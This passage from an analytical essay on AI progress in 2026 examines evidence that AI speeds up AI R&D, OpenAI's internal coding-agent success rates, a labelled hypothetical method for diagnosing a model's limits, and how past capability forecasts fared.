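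The newest explanation is that AI is speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This explanation is compatible with the others and helps account for them, since researchers who work faster can improve pretraining, RL and data.

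### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Work inside a laboratory is a better test of automation than a benchmark is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often coding agents finish research tasks for its own staff without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
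| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In these numbers, success rates on longer tasks are higher than the half-life predicts. With a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% should fall to 21%, but the actual figure is 35%. The March figure is also higher than predicted (13% rather than 5%). Agents may be recovering from errors, or researchers may be choosing easier kinds of work for long tasks.

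If we fit METR's kind of curve to the two bands, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These estimates are very rough because each curve has only two points, but they imply a doubling roughly every five months. That is close to METR's recent trend, though it starts from a much shorter horizon.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons at work with those that forecasters had extrapolated from capability indices, and puts the difference at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. It also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

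Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to the task, while OpenAI's staff know their own code and would finish the same work faster. A task that takes an insider two hours might take a newcomer a day. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, and if they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate understates progress. But differences in timing are unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as 33-fold.

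OpenAI's results vary even more by the kind of work than by its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when writing code that runs and serves models. Too small a model, too little supervision or too little context could each produce such a difference.

Model size could still matter if the same model does both jobs, because serving code may need a stronger model than monitoring does.

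Supervision is less obviously the problem for serving code than for legal strategy, because a program can measure whether the code gives the right output and how fast it runs. But those checks may be slow and expensive if they tie up the processors the code is meant to run on. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for a similar reason.

Missing context seems at least as likely an explanation. Serving code has to fit a company's hardware, its existing code and decisions that engineers may never have written down, while much of what an agent needs to monitor a training run is in the logs. METR warns that most real work relies on this kind of background, which it deliberately left out of its benchmark. Better notes would help the agent here, whereas a larger model without them would still lack the background.

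Another possible explanation is that engineers step in sooner on serving code because mistakes there are more harmful, which stops the agent from finishing alone. We can't use OpenAI's percentages to separate these causes.

### How to diagnose one task

Someone with access to the models can separate them better. Imagine that an engineering firm wants a model to find the causes of faults in factory control software, and has records of 100 past faults whose causes its engineers confirmed. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

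The firm should begin by giving the same files to an experienced engineer who has never seen the plant. If that engineer can't find the causes either, the model lacks context, and the remaining tests will mislead. If the engineer can, the firm proceeds in three steps:

1. It runs the model 100 times on every fault and grades the explanations against the confirmed cause. If correct explanations turn up, the model can do the task. It needs a way to select its good attempts, or training that makes them more common.
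2. On the faults the model never solved, it adds a short hint about method, such as "compare the clocks of the two controllers". If the hint is enough, the model can do the work but doesn't find the approach. Supervision is then the likelier limit, because worked examples or RL on similar faults could teach the approach.
3. On the faults that remain, it tries a larger model from the same family with the same training. If that model does better, size is the likelier limit.

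| Test | Faults solved | Likeliest limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, on average | 22 | |
| Added by the best of 100 attempts | 36 | Selection or training |
| Added by a hint | 19 | Supervision |
| Added by a model four times larger | 8 | Size |
| Never solved | 15 | Unknown |

Given these results, the firm should probably build a simulator that can replay a fault and test a proposed cause, since perfect selection would raise the number of faults solved from 22 to 58. It should also run the larger model on all 100 faults, not only the ones left over. If that model solved 31 with one attempt at each, that would be nine more than now, at perhaps 2.6 times the price per token if prices rise as size to the power 0.7. The simulator could add up to 36, but the firm would have to pay for 100 attempts at each fault.

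The procedure can mislead the firm. Whether a problem counts as "never solved" depends on the number of attempts, and 100 failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only a success rate above about 3%. A model may also fail a long problem every time even though it can do each step fairly often. The firm would then blame the model's size for a failure that RL on shorter problems could fix.

Lenient grading causes the opposite mistake. If the grader accepts 1% of wrong explanations and the model makes 100 attempts at a fault it can't solve, there is a 63% chance that at least one attempt will pass. The firm would then buy a simulator to pick out correct answers when the model hadn't produced any.

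If a model does better with a hint, that doesn't necessarily mean it lacked supervision. A hint that narrows 20 possible causes to two makes guessing easy, so the firm should check whether a much weaker model improves as much with the same hint. If the hint supplies a fact, such as that a sensor was replaced in March, the improvement suggests that the model lacked context rather than supervision. Even if a fair hint about method helps, the model may still be too small, because a larger one might have thought of the method itself.

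Comparing model sizes also requires models that had the same training, and even identical training may suit the larger model better. Outsiders can make this comparison for some open model families, but not for the models they most want to know about.

### What each limit would mean for timing, cost and access

If size is the limit, automation should arrive at a pace set by chips, power and money. It should also spread fairly evenly, because a larger model is better at most things. But the pace would be slow. At the default exponent of 0.34, a task ten times longer needs a model 870 times larger. Ord's estimate of 4,000-fold growth in parameters over seven years is about 3.3-fold a year, so every tenfold increase in task length would take nearly six years. If task length doubles every four months, the same increase takes 13 months.

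The cost of using the models would rise steeply as well. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $2, and the same task takes $120 of an engineer's time. If the price per token rises as model size to the power 0.7, the model needed for ten-hour tasks would cost 114 times as much per token. It would also write ten times as many tokens, so a ten-hour task would cost about $2,280, compared with $1,200 for an engineer. Some long tasks would then not be worth automating until prices fell, even though models could do them. Everyone else would have to rent the largest models from the few companies able to build them.

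If supervision is the limit, the same model would do the ten-hour task for about $20, and most of the expense would come earlier, in building tests, collecting expert judgments and running RL. Automation would come first, perhaps abruptly, in fields where work can be checked cheaply and reliably, and later in fields where results take years to appear, however large the models became.

The ability to automate this work would depend on who has the examples. An insurer with decades of settled claims might train a modest open model on them and automate work that a leading laboratory couldn't. But if training needs 5,000 graded cases and a firm handles 200 a year, the firm would need 25 years to collect enough on its own. Twenty-five such firms could pool enough cases in one year, so an industry body or a software supplier that serves all of them might automate the work first.

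If the returns to spending on model size depend on supervision, and vice versa, forecasts that follow only one of them will go wrong. The RL experiments provide some evidence for this, since larger models gained more from the same increase in RL compute. A field that lacks good ways to check a model's work might show little progress for years, then move quickly when someone supplies those checks, because models have grown stronger in the meantime. Building checks for a model that is still too weak would look like a waste of money until a stronger model arrived.

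This case favours companies that can afford both inputs, at least at first. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of computation a day on agents in October at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, so its real costs are presumably lower. At $120 an hour, an engineer's eight-hour day costs $960. Smaller companies would follow by distilling the results, as they did after R1.

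### How past forecasts fared

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

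Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd also expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they had reached 94% by September 2026.

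Software forecasts also underestimated progress, but by less. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but within two months she thought that was much too conservative.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. At the low end, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%.

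Short-term forecasts have been more accurate than this record suggests. Epoch AI compared median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected models to score 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. Their only large error was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

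The forecasting errors are largest where answers are easy to check, which fits the idea that forecasters underestimated what RL could do with a good signal. Anyone who thought harder mathematics required much larger models would have predicted progress that was too slow for the same reason. But the pattern may have other causes, since progress in mathematics also doesn't depend on customers, permissions or changes to workplaces. Forecasts about the wider economy were much more accurate. At the end of 2025, 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI assistance, while most forecasters had expected 4%. Todd and most others also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment.
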